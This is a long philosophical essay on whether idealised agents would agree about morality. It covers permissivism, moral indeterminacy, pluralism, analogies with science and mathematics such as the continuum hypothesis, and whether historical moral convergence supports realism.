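Roger White made the best-known case against permissivism in his 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness". Suppose a juror's evidence makes it reasonable to believe that Smith is guilty and equally reasonable to believe that he is innocent. White asks what the juror gains by weighing the evidence. The juror could instead take a pill that gives him one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be reasonable, and it seems he would be just as likely to be right. Since that is an absurd way to decide whether someone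 is guilty, White concludes that the evidence can't support both beliefs.

Many permissivists reply that people also have their own standards for interpreting evidence, such as how strongly they prefer simple explanations to ones that explain more. A juror who trusts her standards expects them to lead her to the truth, and the pill might give her a belief that conflicts with them. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends this reply, admits that the juror has no independent reason to trust her own standards over someone else's.

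In *Permissivist Evidentialism*, Jackson accepts that some of our beliefs are arbitrary but denies that this makes them irrational, just as it isn't irrational to take any spoon from a drawer of equally good spoons. This comparison doesn't seem to help much with moral beliefs, because any of the spoons will do, but Ruth and the Martian can't both be right if there is one truth about compulsory saving. Jackson answers that evidence is a fallible guide to the truth and is sometimes too complicated to support a single conclusion. Richard Feldman thinks we should suspend judgment in such cases. Jackson objects that we would then have to suspend judgment about abortion, euthanasia and much of philosophy, and that someone who cares more about gaining true beliefs than avoiding false ones may reasonably risk being wrong.

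Some of her examples support only a mild form of permissivism. When you read the middle lines of an eye chart, you may reasonably believe that a blurry letter is a D or suspend judgment, but it doesn't follow that you may reasonably believe it isn't a D. Ruth and the Martian can reasonably contradict each other only if moral evidence is more like the evidence in her murder trial example, where one juror may reasonably believe that the defendant did it and another that someone else did. White attacked this stronger form of permissivism.

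*On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* argues that White's arguments fail, while *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* (2023) objects that permissivists look for counterexamples without explaining when evidence is permissive. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* (2022) notes that if White is right, at least one side in every philosophical dispute has responded irrationally to the evidence that both sides share.

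But White's view wouldn't guarantee that Ruth and the Martian agree. It applies to people with the same evidence, and many philosophers count moral intuitions as evidence. Ideal conditions give them the same non-moral facts, but not the same intuitions. If Ruth tells the Martian that compulsory saving strikes her as insulting, he learns that she has this intuition, but he still doesn't share it. A defender of the entailment claim would have to show that all ideal agents have the same intuitions, or that Ruth's intuition should count as much for the Martian as it does for her.

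### Questions with no answer

Suppose instead that the moral facts settle only roughly how much liberty matters. They rule out giving it less than 40% or more than 60% of the weight, but no weighting in between is more correct than another. Jailing critics is then wrong and seat-belt laws are right, because every weighting in this range gives those results. There is no answer to whether compulsory saving is right, because different weightings in the range give different results.

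Philosophers usually attribute such gaps to vagueness or to incommensurable values. Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* borrows an example from Sorensen. Taking one millilitre of someone's blood for tests is fine, but taking 5,000 is wrong. It seems absurd that there is an exact millilitre at which it becomes wrong, so there must be borderline cases, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

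Two values are incommensurable if there is no common measure for comparing them precisely, which is different from a tie. If compulsory saving and leaving people free were exactly equally good, a slightly larger pension would make compulsory saving better. But if only the rough range is fixed, raising the welfare score from 5 to 5.5 doesn't settle the matter, because Ruth's total would still be below zero (−0.2) and the Martian's still above it (+1.7). The matter is settled only once the welfare score passes 6.

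Brink and Shafer-Landau, both realists, use indeterminacy to explain some moral disagreement. Shafer-Landau argues that if no single verdict is correct, it isn't surprising that even idealised agents fail to settle on one. This position is still realist, because realism requires only that there are some moral truths.

Constantinescu argues that non-naturalist realists can't use this explanation. They believe that moral properties are independent of our minds and can't be reduced to natural properties. They could say that "wrong" refers to a property that is itself vague, but he argues that this property would turn out to depend on our minds or to be reducible. Or they could say that it refers to a property with sharp boundaries. Then there would be an exact millilitre at which taking blood becomes wrong, although nobody could ever discover it. He thinks such hidden boundaries conflict with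 other non-naturalist beliefs, such as that moral facts by their nature give us reasons.

Accepting indeterminacy doesn't commit anyone to realism, either. In *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, Gamester argues that expressivists can make sense of borderline cases, even though such cases seem to be a problem for them.

### Would careful people notice?

If there is no answer about compulsory saving, Ruth and the Martian should be able to find this out in ideal conditions. Parfit thought that people who disagree about whether an act is wrong may mistakenly assume that it must be either wrong or not wrong, and that they might often stop disagreeing if they gave up this assumption. So if a moral question is indeterminate, we should expect good inquirers to agree that it has no answer rather than keep arguing about it.

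According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Loeb, Folke Tersman, and Laura and François Schroeter have objected that the moral questions most likely to be vague aren't the ones that competent people dispute most fiercely. People don't campaign about the exact amount of blood a doctor may take, for example. Opponents of capital punishment don't think it is a borderline case of wrongness, and many opponents of abortion think it is clearly wrong from conception.

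Incommensurability avoids part of this objection, since fierce disputes often involve a conflict between important values, such as a dying person's autonomy and the protection of life. Indeterminacy may also be hard to recognise. Philosophers disagree about whether it even exists, and Ronald Dworkin, for example, thought that moral questions always have determinate answers. But these replies mostly help explain why people disagree in actual conditions. To explain disagreement under ideal conditions, a realist has to say that even ideal inquirers might be unable to tell a question with no answer from a very difficult one.

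### Several outlooks, all correct

Ruth's outlook, which condemns compulsory saving, and the Martian's, which approves of it, might both be correct, as some philosophers think rival mathematical systems are. If so, Ruth and the Martian could understand the situation perfectly and each keep their own outlook without being mistaken, while admitting that the other's is just as good.

However, if Ruth and the Martian mean the same thing by "right" and are both simply correct, then compulsory saving is both right and not right, which is a contradiction. A pluralist can avoid this by saying that each verdict is true relative to an outlook. Some relativists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses, say that Ruth and the Martian accept and reject the same claim, but that its truth varies with the standards of whoever is assessing it. Any observer can then count at most one of them as right,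 so their disagreement is genuine. But if the standards are just the ones the assessor happens to accept, the view isn't realism.

Pluralists can think that some outlooks are better than others. Davis mentions a version of relativism on which a set of equally good frameworks is better than everything outside it. The set might include Ruth's and the Martian's weightings but not Caligula's values. If what excludes Caligula's values doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, a pluralist can be a realist about the verdicts that all the good outlooks share and a relativist about the rest. In practice this is very similar to indeterminacy, since both views imply that jailing critics is wrong and that nothing beyond the individual outlooks settles whether compulsory saving is right. They differ about whether Ruth is mistaken if she insists that compulsory saving is wrong.

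Some realists would find this unsatisfying. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, describe "ardent" realists, who think reality favours certain ways of valuing and acting. An ardent realist could accept that reality sometimes favours neither side, but not that it favours both Ruth's ranking over the Martian's and the Martian's over Ruth's.

Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, considers a related objection to reductive realism, the view that moral properties are natural properties. Critics say that on this view two people who make conflicting judgments can both be right. Streumer answers that reductive realists can copy the moves that many expressivists make, and that the remaining difference between the two views is then unimportant. If he is right, whether we call a pluralist a realist may also matter less than it seems.

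Pluralism also makes it harder to learn from disagreement. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, notes that on some relativist views, moral disagreements between communities have no epistemic significance because they are always faultless. On such a view, meeting the Martian would give Ruth no reason to wonder whether she had missed something. That seems wrong, since a thoughtful person who disagrees with her about compulsory saving might well have noticed something she hasn't.

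### Mistakes without a malfunction

Davis's divergentism implies that at least one of Ruth and the Martian is mistaken, but that they might still disagree forever under ideal conditions. He thinks that one of them has made a *bare mistake*, such as giving too much weight to a principle. If someone misreads a sign, we can explain the mistake by their poor eyesight, without saying what was on the sign. But we can't explain a bare mistake without arguing about the disputed question.

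Davis's example is Judith Thomson's comparison of a pregnancy that happens despite contraception to a burglar who breaks in through a locked window. Thomson thinks the homeowner needn't let the burglar stay. Two people might know all the relevant facts and arguments and still disagree about whether the comparison is good.

Davis defends this only for views on which moral truth depends on us, though it may look like a weak form of realism. On those views, our rules for making moral claims help determine which claims are true. Following the rules requires judgment, so two people can follow them without any error of fact or logic and reach opposite conclusions. The rules still require both to present their conclusions as uniquely true. Davis compares this to a game whose rules don't allow a tie but never settle who won. He thinks nothing similar can happen with beliefs about physical objects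 or mathematics.

He also considers changing the rules, so that people who disagree deeply would have to say that the truth is unknowable, that there isn't one, or that it is relative. He thinks this would make it harder to live together. A country either executes people or doesn't, and telling its citizens that there is no fact about whether it should won't help them decide.

Davis explains why people keep arguing with conviction better than the appeal to indeterminacy does, but it is less clear what makes one of them mistaken. He says that there is no deep fact about who has made the bare mistake. If our rules don't identify the mistaken person either, "one of them is wrong" seems to mean little more than "each of them may call the other wrong". Wright once defended a similar view but gave it up. A realist can accept bare mistakes and say that independent moral facts make one of them wrong,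 but she then has to explain how a person can miss such a fact without any defect or lack of relevant information.

### Fixed points and open questions

Lukas Gloor thinks morality has some fixed points but is otherwise underdetermined, so that careful reflection rules out many outlooks and leaves several. In the example, the fixed points might include the verdicts on jailing critics and compulsory seat belts, while reflection wouldn't settle whether to make people save. Since Gloor ties moral truth to agreement, he counts the fixed points as moral facts only in a weak sense. Someone who thought the same fixed points held regardless of what anyone would agree on could be a realist.

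Gloor is most confident that people won't converge on which outcomes are good, because he finds that discussions of this always get stuck in the same places. People have different goals in life, and he thinks some of these differences are legitimate. That puts him closer to plural correctness than to the view that these questions have no answer, since Ruth could commit herself to caring more about liberty without making a mistake.

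He used to share Parfit's hope of future agreement. He now thinks that as we get a more complete picture of the possible positions, we should become more confident that no new consideration will change everything. This seems reasonable, but feeling that we have seen all the options is only moderately good evidence that we have, and the positions he has surveyed all come from human beings.

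## Is agreement in science and mathematics a good model for ethics?

Ruth and the Martian would probably agree that the Earth is closer to the Sun than Mars is, and that 17 is a prime number. People who expect all rational agents to agree about morality often have this kind of agreement in mind. Scientists and mathematicians from very different cultures share many beliefs, apparently because there are facts for them to find. If there are moral facts, we might expect the same in ethics. How good this comparison is depends on why scientists and mathematicians agree.

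### Williams on science and ethics

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams argues that the way things are could be the best explanation of agreement in science but not of agreement in ethics. He allows that humans might one day agree about ethics, so his contrast doesn't depend on how much people actually agree.

Richard Rorty and others objected that "the world" can't explain agreement in any subject. If "the world" means the grass and stars we already believe in, saying that grass explains our beliefs about grass is trivial. If it means something prior to every description, we can't say anything about it, so it can't explain anything.

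Williams answered that some of our beliefs depend on our own peculiarities much more than others. Grass is green to creatures with eyes like ours, but a creature with no eyes could measure the light that grass reflects. The beliefs that depend least on who holds them make up what Williams called the *absolute conception* of the world, a description that any competent investigators could arrive at, however different they were from us. This conception should also help explain how we arrived at it and why the world looks different to different creatures. Physics and biology might explain why grass looks green to Ruth and some other colour to the Martian. The explanation shows how each of them gets knowledge of the same grass, so neither has to stop trusting their eyes.

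Williams thought that ethics is connected to the facts. Words such as "coward" and "brutality" describe as well as judge, and people who share such a word mostly agree about when it applies. He even thought that members of a traditional society who never questioned their moral concepts could have moral knowledge. They run into difficulty when they meet another society and ask whether their own concepts are good. A social scientist might explain how these concepts help them get along with one another. But every society that functions has concepts that do this, so the explanation doesn't show that theirs is a good way to live. They can only settle that with more ethical argument.

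A realist could reply that scientists also rely on science to explain why we can trust our eyes, so she should be able to rely on her moral beliefs to explain why other people get morality wrong. Williams thought that a theory of perception can explain people's errors in general but an ethical theory can't, and that we have too many other good explanations of why moral outlooks differ. But realists can explain moral error by pointing to self-interest and prejudice, for example, and much of Williams's case rests on his not being able to see how moral truths could bring about agreement. Heal (2009), in *Ethics and the Absolute Conception*, argues that his case is unclear and incomplete in important ways. Williams's case seems strongest as a challenge to realists to explain how moral truths could bring about agreement.

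### What makes scientists agree

In 1912, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Many geologists thought this was absurd, and the dispute went on for about fifty years. In the 1960s, surveys of the sea floor found stripes of magnetised rock in matching patterns on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, as we would expect if new sea floor forms at the ridges and spreads outwards. Most geologists soon changed their minds.

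Nobody thinks that fifty years of disagreement about whether continents move showed that there was no fact of the matter. If realism about geology can be compatible with long disagreement, realism about ethics can be too.

The dispute over Wegener's theory ended, though, because geologists who rejected it could still agree with its supporters about magnetometer readings. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, point out that scientists almost all agree about their observations, even when they disagree about how to explain them. Biologists can also partly explain why these observations are reliable, by describing how our senses work and why they evolved to detect objects around us. In ethics, people with rival theories can agree about who was hurt and how badly, but they often have different intuitions about whether the act was wrong, and they use these intuitions as evidence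 to choose between theories.

Scientific theories also make predictions that their opponents can check. The claim that slavery is unjust doesn't seem to predict anything a defender of slavery would have to notice and couldn't explain. He can agree that enslaved people will suffer and rebel, and still think slavery is just.

Finally, false beliefs about the physical world tend to harm the people who act on them. An engineer whose theory is wrong may see her bridge fall down. A moral mistake often harms someone else instead, and slaveholders made a great deal of money from theirs. A moral code can also ruin the society that follows it, for example by causing endless feuds. That gives its members a reason to change the code, but whether a code ruins or enriches a society doesn't settle whether it is correct.

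Even in science, reasoning well doesn't guarantee agreement. Someone who thinks past regularities are about to end could have consistent beliefs, and would be more likely to die from acting on them than to give them up. So the agreement among scientists partly reflects a shared trust in induction, which procedural rationality doesn't require.

Physicists also disagree about questions their evidence doesn't settle. They agree about what quantum mechanics predicts, but they have argued since the 1920s about what it implies about the world. Several rival interpretations make the same predictions in every experiment anyone can perform. Many physicists still think one interpretation is true. They are realists who don't expect the evidence to produce agreement, and McGrath thinks moral realists can take the same position.

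### Proofs and axioms

Mathematicians agree that there are infinitely many primes, even though they can't do experiments to find this out. This makes mathematics look like a better model for ethics than geology is.

Mathematicians agree largely because they have proofs. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Mathematicians usually write much less formal proofs, but they can normally tell whether one would convince an expert that a formal proof exists. They sometimes argue about this for years, as they have about Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture. But according to Scientific American's *Is mathematics like science pluralistic*, they don't conclude that there is no fact about whether the proof is correct.

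A proof shows only that a theorem follows from the axioms, and mathematicians disagree about some of those. Justin Clarke-Doane, who compares the two subjects at length in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), says in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) that our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident than our moral beliefs, and no easier to prove. Ruth can "prove" that the Martian's sport is wrong from the axiom that causing pain for amusement is wrong, but the Martian can check every step and still reject the axiom.

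The axiom of choice illustrates how mathematicians argue about axioms. It says, roughly, that we can pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, however large the collection. It implies that for any two sets, either they are the same size or one is larger, which seems obviously right. It also implies that we can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and put them back together as two balls of the original size, which seems obviously wrong. A mathematician has to decide whether to give up the axiom or her intuitions about space. Ash and Clarke-Doane call this method of weighing axioms against intuitions reflective equilibrium, which many philosophers also use in ethics. They think that mathematicians' intuitions differ much as philosophers' do.

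### Parallel lines

Suppose a straight line crosses two others, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that the two lines will meet on that side if extended far enough.

For example, take two lines that cross a third line one unit apart, one at 90° and the other at 80°. In Euclid's geometry, they meet about 5.7 units away. In hyperbolic geometry, where lines that start close together can curve away from each other, they never meet. With the standard choice of unit, they would meet only if the second angle were less than about 40°. Hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, so nobody can refute either one by deriving a contradiction from it.

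The question of which geometry describes the space we live in has an answer, and physicists can look for it by measuring. But in pure mathematics, it makes little sense to ask which geometry is true. Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, says that an answer would only tell us which kind of lines we were talking about. Euclid's parallel postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, and we can study both.

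### Many universes of sets

Some mathematicians and philosophers think the same is true of set theory, which most mathematicians treat as the foundation of their subject. Their main example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

Two sets are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. Georg Cantor proved that we can't pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers (the points on a line), so there are more real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that there is no size in between, so any infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers.

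The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it, assuming the axioms are consistent. Cohen's method, called *forcing*, takes a universe of sets that satisfies the axioms and adds new sets to it. If we add enough new real numbers, the hypothesis is false in the larger universe. We can then make it true again by adding a pairing between one of the smallest in-between sets and the real numbers. *The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins 2011) compares the hypothesis to a light switch that set theorists can turn on and off.

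Most realists about sets have held that only one of these universes is real, and that the hypothesis is true or false in it even if we never find out which. Hamkins thinks that all of the universes are real, and that the question is already settled because we know in great detail where the hypothesis holds and where it fails. *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) notes that his position rests on controversial philosophical claims.

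Set theorists used to hope that someone would find an obviously true axiom that settled the continuum hypothesis. Hamkins thinks this is now impossible, because an axiom would stop seeming obvious to them once they learned that it ruled out universes they had worked in for years. Chris Freiling proposed such an axiom in 1986. Suppose we give every real number a list of other real numbers, where each list is no longer than the list of whole numbers. If we throw two darts at the number line, the second will almost certainly miss everything on the first dart's list, and the first will almost certainly miss everything on the second's. So there should be two numbers that aren't on each other's lists.

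Freiling's axiom sounds harmless, but it implies that the continuum hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, we can order the real numbers so that each has no more predecessors than there are whole numbers. If we let each number's list be its predecessors, then for any two numbers, the earlier one is on the later one's list, which contradicts the axiom. Mathematicians mostly treated Freiling's argument as a warning against trusting simple intuitions about darts.

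In ethics, too, a principle such as "always do what prevents the most suffering" can seem obvious until we learn that it would require us to frame an innocent man if that prevented the most suffering. This shows why we can't expect a single obvious axiom to end the argument, though it doesn't show that there is no correct principle.

Many mathematicians find it obvious that a larger set must have more subsets, but set theorists know of universes where this is false and refuse to make it an axiom. Hamkins also suggests that if someone had used it early on to prove an important theorem, it might have become a standard axiom, and universes where it fails might now seem strange. If he is right, even mathematicians' agreement about axioms depends partly on their history, which Martians would not share.

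### Why ethics isn't like geometry

Clarke-Doane calls this kind of view *pluralism*. A pluralist about sets thinks there are many concepts like our concept of a set, each true of something that exists independently of us. This would explain how we can know about sets. If there were only one universe of sets, we could easily have adopted the wrong axioms and never found out, but if there are enough universes, any consistent axioms are true of one of them.

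Pluralism is a form of realism, but Clarke-Doane thinks it takes away the objectivity of mathematics, by which he means that when two people disagree, only one of them can be right. Mathematicians who accept pluralism don't have to keep disagreeing, though. If Ruth and the Martian use different axioms, each can accept that the other's are true of a different universe, and then they can argue only about which universe is more interesting.

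We can try to treat ethics like geometry, with many concepts like "ought", each true of different acts. But a surgeon who learns that she ought to kill one patient to save five, and ought-twin not to, is in the same position as Clarke-Doane's visitor to Moral Twin Earth. Someone who knows which kind of line we mean has no further question about whether the lines meet, and can study both geometries. The surgeon still has to decide whether to kill the patient, because she can't both kill him and spare him.

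Williams similarly argued that every consistent piece of mathematics is part of mathematics, even if nobody finds it interesting, but consistent moral outlooks can conflict in ways that keep them from all belonging to one ethics.

Clarke-Doane concludes that facts, even moral facts, don't settle what to do. He relies on the rule of logic that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add another. If the fact that the surgeon ought to kill the patient settled whether to kill him, it would still do so after she learned that she ought-twin not to. But she could know both facts and still wonder what to do.

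He admits that the rule doesn't strictly apply, because a decision isn't a statement that can follow from others. Much good reasoning breaks the rule anyway. For example, you can use a timetable to decide when to go to the station until you learn that it is out of date. A realist can say that facts about what we ought to do settle our decisions in this less strict way, and that learning about "ought-twin" gives the surgeon no reason to hesitate. But she then has to explain why, which is the problem Eklund raised about choosing between normative concepts.

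In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) discusses two objections from McGrath. One is that some facts settle practical-looking questions, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that what we ought to expect doesn't follow from what will happen, just as no "ought" follows from an "is". This reply isn't very convincing, because someone who knew for certain that it would rain would hardly need to ask whether to expect rain.

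McGrath also objects that "ought" might have no rivals, in which case there would be no "ought-twin" to worry about. Clarke-Doane answers that we could still ask whether to be guided at all by facts about what is good. He thinks we should help a drowning child even if we suppose, impossibly, that helping wouldn't be good. Many realists would say that we can't really suppose this, because the child's danger makes helping good.

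Clarke-Doane also suggests that people may keep disagreeing about morality because they are really arguing about what to do. If they only wanted the truth, he says, we might expect them to become agnostic. This seems partly right, since a country has to have some law about abortion even if its citizens are unsure what is right. But people can act without being confident. A doctor may have to choose a treatment before she is sure of the diagnosis, and she can admit that she is guessing.

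### Would a Martian share our arithmetic?

Clarke-Doane makes an exception to his pluralism for arithmetic. The claim that some axioms never lead to a contradiction is in effect a claim about whole numbers, because we can number all the possible proofs and ask whether any number belongs to a proof of a contradiction. A computer could check the proofs one by one, and it would either find a contradiction and stop or run forever. It is hard to believe that the outcome depends on whose concept of number we use. Physicists also need there to be a fact about whether a theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory implies every prediction and so no experiment could support it.

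Hamkins is less sure. He thinks that when we describe the whole numbers as "1, 2, 3 and so on", we rely on our concept of a set to explain "and so on", so different concepts of set might give us different whole numbers. He expects that mathematicians will eventually find a way to alter arithmetic as freely as they now alter universes of sets. But this would only affect claims about all the numbers at once, so 7 + 5 = 12 would still be true in every version of arithmetic he has in mind.

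We can reasonably expect a Martian who builds computers or spacecraft to share our basic arithmetic. This gives us little reason to expect him to share our ethics, because arithmetic is useful whatever he wants. Caligula needs to count his prisoners as accurately as a doctor needs to count her patients, and a wrong count will cause trouble for either of them. But believing that cruelty is permissible causes trouble mainly for people who care about its victims or have to answer to someone who does.

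Williams thought that the only kind of objectivity that made sense for ethics would come from discovering what sort of life is best for human beings, and he doubted we would discover much. Even if we did, he expected our ethics to connect us to extraterrestrials only through rules of mutual restraint, like those in a non-aggression treaty. Such a treaty might stop the Martian from hurting Ruth, but he could keep to it while believing there is nothing wrong with causing pain for amusement.

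## Is the moral agreement we do find evidence for moral realism?

We can observe moral agreement only among humans, who now agree about some questions that used to divide them. Slavery, for example, is illegal in every country, and hardly anyone defends it. Such agreement is evidence for realism only if it is more likely when there are moral truths we can find than when there are not. Whether it is depends on how people came to agree.

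### When agreement is a sign of truth

Suppose two judges separately answer a question that has ten possible answers, only one of them correct. Each judge finds the correct answer 70% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones. They are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and give the same wrong answer 1% of the time, so they agree 50% of the time. If they were guessing, they would agree 10% of the time, so their agreement is five times as likely if they are good judges as if they are guessing.

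Now suppose both judges copy their answers from the same book. They will always agree, whether or not the book is right, so their agreement is no evidence that it is.

| How the judges answer | How often they agree | How often the answer they agree on is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, each right 70% of the time | 50% | 98% |
| Separately, by guessing | 10% | 10% |
| From the same book, which is right 70% of the time | 100% | 70% |
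| From the same book, whose author guessed | 100% | 10% |
| Separately, but the same wrong answer tempts each of them 80% of the time | 64% | less than 0.1% |

The two judges in the last row have never met or read the same book, but the same thing misleads them both, as an optical illusion might. They agree more often than the good judges do, and they are almost always wrong. So agreement is evidence of truth only if people reach it independently, which requires that they don't copy each other and that their mistakes have separate causes.

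### The case from history

According to Hassan, Michael Smith gave three reasons for thinking that moral disagreement isn't hopeless. We already agree about a lot. Where we disagree, we can often explain why, for instance by someone's ignorance of the facts or poor reasoning. And people have settled disagreements that once looked just as hopeless, such as those over workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, partly through moral argument. Smith concluded that moral argument tends to produce agreement because people are discovering moral truths.

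David Brink adds that these changes have nearly all gone in the same direction. When informed people have reflected on a practice such as slavery, they have moved from approving of it to disapproving, and hardly ever back. We wouldn't expect that pattern if people were guessing.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, makes the most detailed case of this kind. By "liberalism" he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He argues that the world has been moving toward it for centuries:

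- Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.
- Most of the world has abolished judicial torture, and every country has abolished slavery.
- In 1800, no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are.
- Conquerors used to earn titles like "the Great", and now people would be more likely to call them criminals.

Huemer thinks that natural selection can't explain the spread of liberal values. If these values had always helped people to have more children, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they never helped, selection can't explain why people hold them now. If they started to help only recently, there hasn't been enough time for selection to spread them. For example, racial segregation ended in the United States in the 1960s, and it's implausible that this happened because racists had started having fewer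 children.

Cultures can change much faster than genes, but Huemer thinks cultural explanations of moral change depend on too many coincidences. Even if countries gave up slavery because it didn't suit industrial economies, that wouldn't explain why they also gave women the vote, stopped torturing suspects and came to see war as less glorious. These changes all fit a single moral outlook, and he thinks the simplest explanation is that this outlook is correct.

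On his account, people discovered this gradually, without anyone having to be a moral genius. At any time, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes. They find it easier to accept a view close to the usual one than a radically different one. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought atheists couldn't be trusted to keep a promise. Reformers tend to reason better than their opponents, and are often writers or leaders with unusual influence. Once they have persuaded people, the next generation can go a little further.

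Huemer argues that slavery's injustice can explain its abolition even if injustice can't cause anything, because a fact can explain an event by making it predictable. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust, then the injustice of slavery made its abolition likely.

The argument depends on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Huemer supports it by appealing to our ability to learn some truths just by thinking, as we do in mathematics. An anti-realist won't grant that this ability works for ethics. Huemer can still argue that it best explains the trend, but then he has to show that the other explanations are worse.

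We also cannot count each country as a separate judge. Huemer lists the dates on which 49 countries abolished slavery, but many of those countries influenced one another. Britain, for example, banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then used treaties and its navy to pressure others, including Brazil and Zanzibar. When a government abolishes something because a stronger government insists on it, we learn little about what its people would have concluded on their own.

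### Are values still converging?

We can check the last few decades more directly, because the World Values Survey has repeatedly asked people in many countries the same questions, including whether divorce and homosexuality are ever justifiable. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed its data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values had moved further apart overall, most of all for values about tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. But neighbouring countries became more alike.

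This counts against the view that the whole world is converging on liberal values, but it doesn't refute Huemer. Countries can all become more liberal while the gaps between them widen. If acceptance of divorce rises from 20% to 80% in one country and from 10% to 30% in another, the gap grows from 10 points to 50. Forty years is also short compared with the centuries he has in mind, and the survey doesn't show that people are changing their minds about slavery or torture.

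Still, the result matters for the argument from agreement. If people were independently discovering the same moral truths, we might expect distant countries to become more alike too. When mainly neighbouring countries converge, they seem more likely to be influencing each other or responding to similar conditions.

### Agreeing for other reasons

Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that people have come to agree more, and asks what other than moral truth could have caused it. Moral argument can produce agreement for bad reasons. A good speaker can win with a bad argument, and people are more easily persuaded by someone attractive. In one study, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when it came from an attractive woman.

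People also dislike standing out. In an experiment from the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary point of light in a dark room and asked them how far it moved. Their answers varied widely when they were alone but converged when they were in groups.

David Sobel points out that moral arguments have often been "addressed to those poorly positioned to object". A conquered people may accept their rulers' morality after losing the schools, books and institutions that supported their own. Sometimes the pressure is more open. Hassan mentions the tax that non-Muslims paid in early Islamic states, which gave them a reason to convert, and the Danish nobles who became Christian when Christianity offered wealth and protection from the Germans. The converts' descendants grew up believing what their ancestors had accepted for convenience.

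People may also agree because they value agreement. A football team needs all its players to wear the same colour, but it doesn't much matter which. Similarly, a community might settle on a shared moral rule mainly so that its members can get along.

None of these examples explains why so many changes have gone in the same direction. Hassan explains this with *genealogies*, accounts of how moral beliefs developed out of earlier customs and feelings. Friedrich Nietzsche, for example, thought that oppressed people came to value equality and compassion because they resented the powerful and needed protection from them. If equality spread because it protects the weak, we would expect people to keep extending it as they found new ways it could protect them. That would look like moral progress whether or not equality is objectively valuable.

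Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the historical argument. This seems too strong. A detective can reasonably think one suspect is guilty even though another might be. The argument fails only if some rival explanation is about as good as the realist one, so it matters whether anyone has developed such a rival.

### Cofnas's explanation

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, tries to give a single explanation for the whole trend. A *debunking* explanation is one that accounts for a belief without assuming that it is true. His goes roughly like this:

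1. Our distant ancestors probably lived like chimpanzees, in groups where one male dominated the others.
2. A couple of hundred thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers banded together against these males and set up fairly equal societies, at least among men.
3. Farming made larger populations possible, and these needed leaders and armies. Hierarchical societies then conquered or absorbed the more equal ones.
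4. Most people in a hierarchy dislike being bullied and push back when they can, though this is much harder against an army than against one strong man.
5. As societies become safer, people become more sensitive to violence and find it easier to empathise with others, which makes them more liberal still.

The evidence for the second step comes mostly from twentieth-century studies of hunter-gatherers. Cofnas says that no recorded group of nomadic foragers lets one man give orders to another, and that all have strict rules about sharing food. Modern foragers may not be typical of ancient ones, and he admits that theories about the distant past are always controversial. But if he is right, part of what Huemer calls progress is a return to how people lived before farming.

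He also argues that much of the decline in violence doesn't reflect a change in values. Signs of violent injury appear on 13.4% of the hunter-gatherer skeletons in one analysis, but on only 2.7% of the skeletons of Incas, Aztecs and Mayans, who lived in states. This is probably because states were better at stopping murder, not because people discovered it was wrong when they moved to cities. The murder rate in the United States has halved since the 1990s, and few people think Americans disapproved of murder much less back then.

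Cofnas thinks self-interest also explains the order in which people gained rights. The American revolutionaries declared that all men were created equal, but kept slaves. In 1780, an enslaved woman called Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which contained a similar phrase, and successfully sued for her freedom. The French revolutionaries fought for liberty and equality, then banned women's political clubs. Cofnas asks why each group left everyone else out if it had recognised a moral truth about equality.

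This evidence doesn't favour him as much as he suggests. Huemer also expects rights to spread gradually, because people find it hard to move far from the views they grew up with. He would say the revolutionaries were like Locke, who was right about tolerance but didn't see how far it should extend.

Self-interest can't explain concern for those who have no power to demand it, such as animals, or why so many people who had never been enslaved campaigned against slavery. Cofnas explains both by empathy. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to make readers feel for enslaved people, and the novel helped turn many readers against slavery. A realist could answer that empathy is how we detect moral truths. But empathy seems to have evolved because it helped our ancestors look after relatives and cooperate with people who would return the favour, much as Sharon Street argued about moral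 judgments in general. Cofnas therefore thinks realists have to show why we should trust it.

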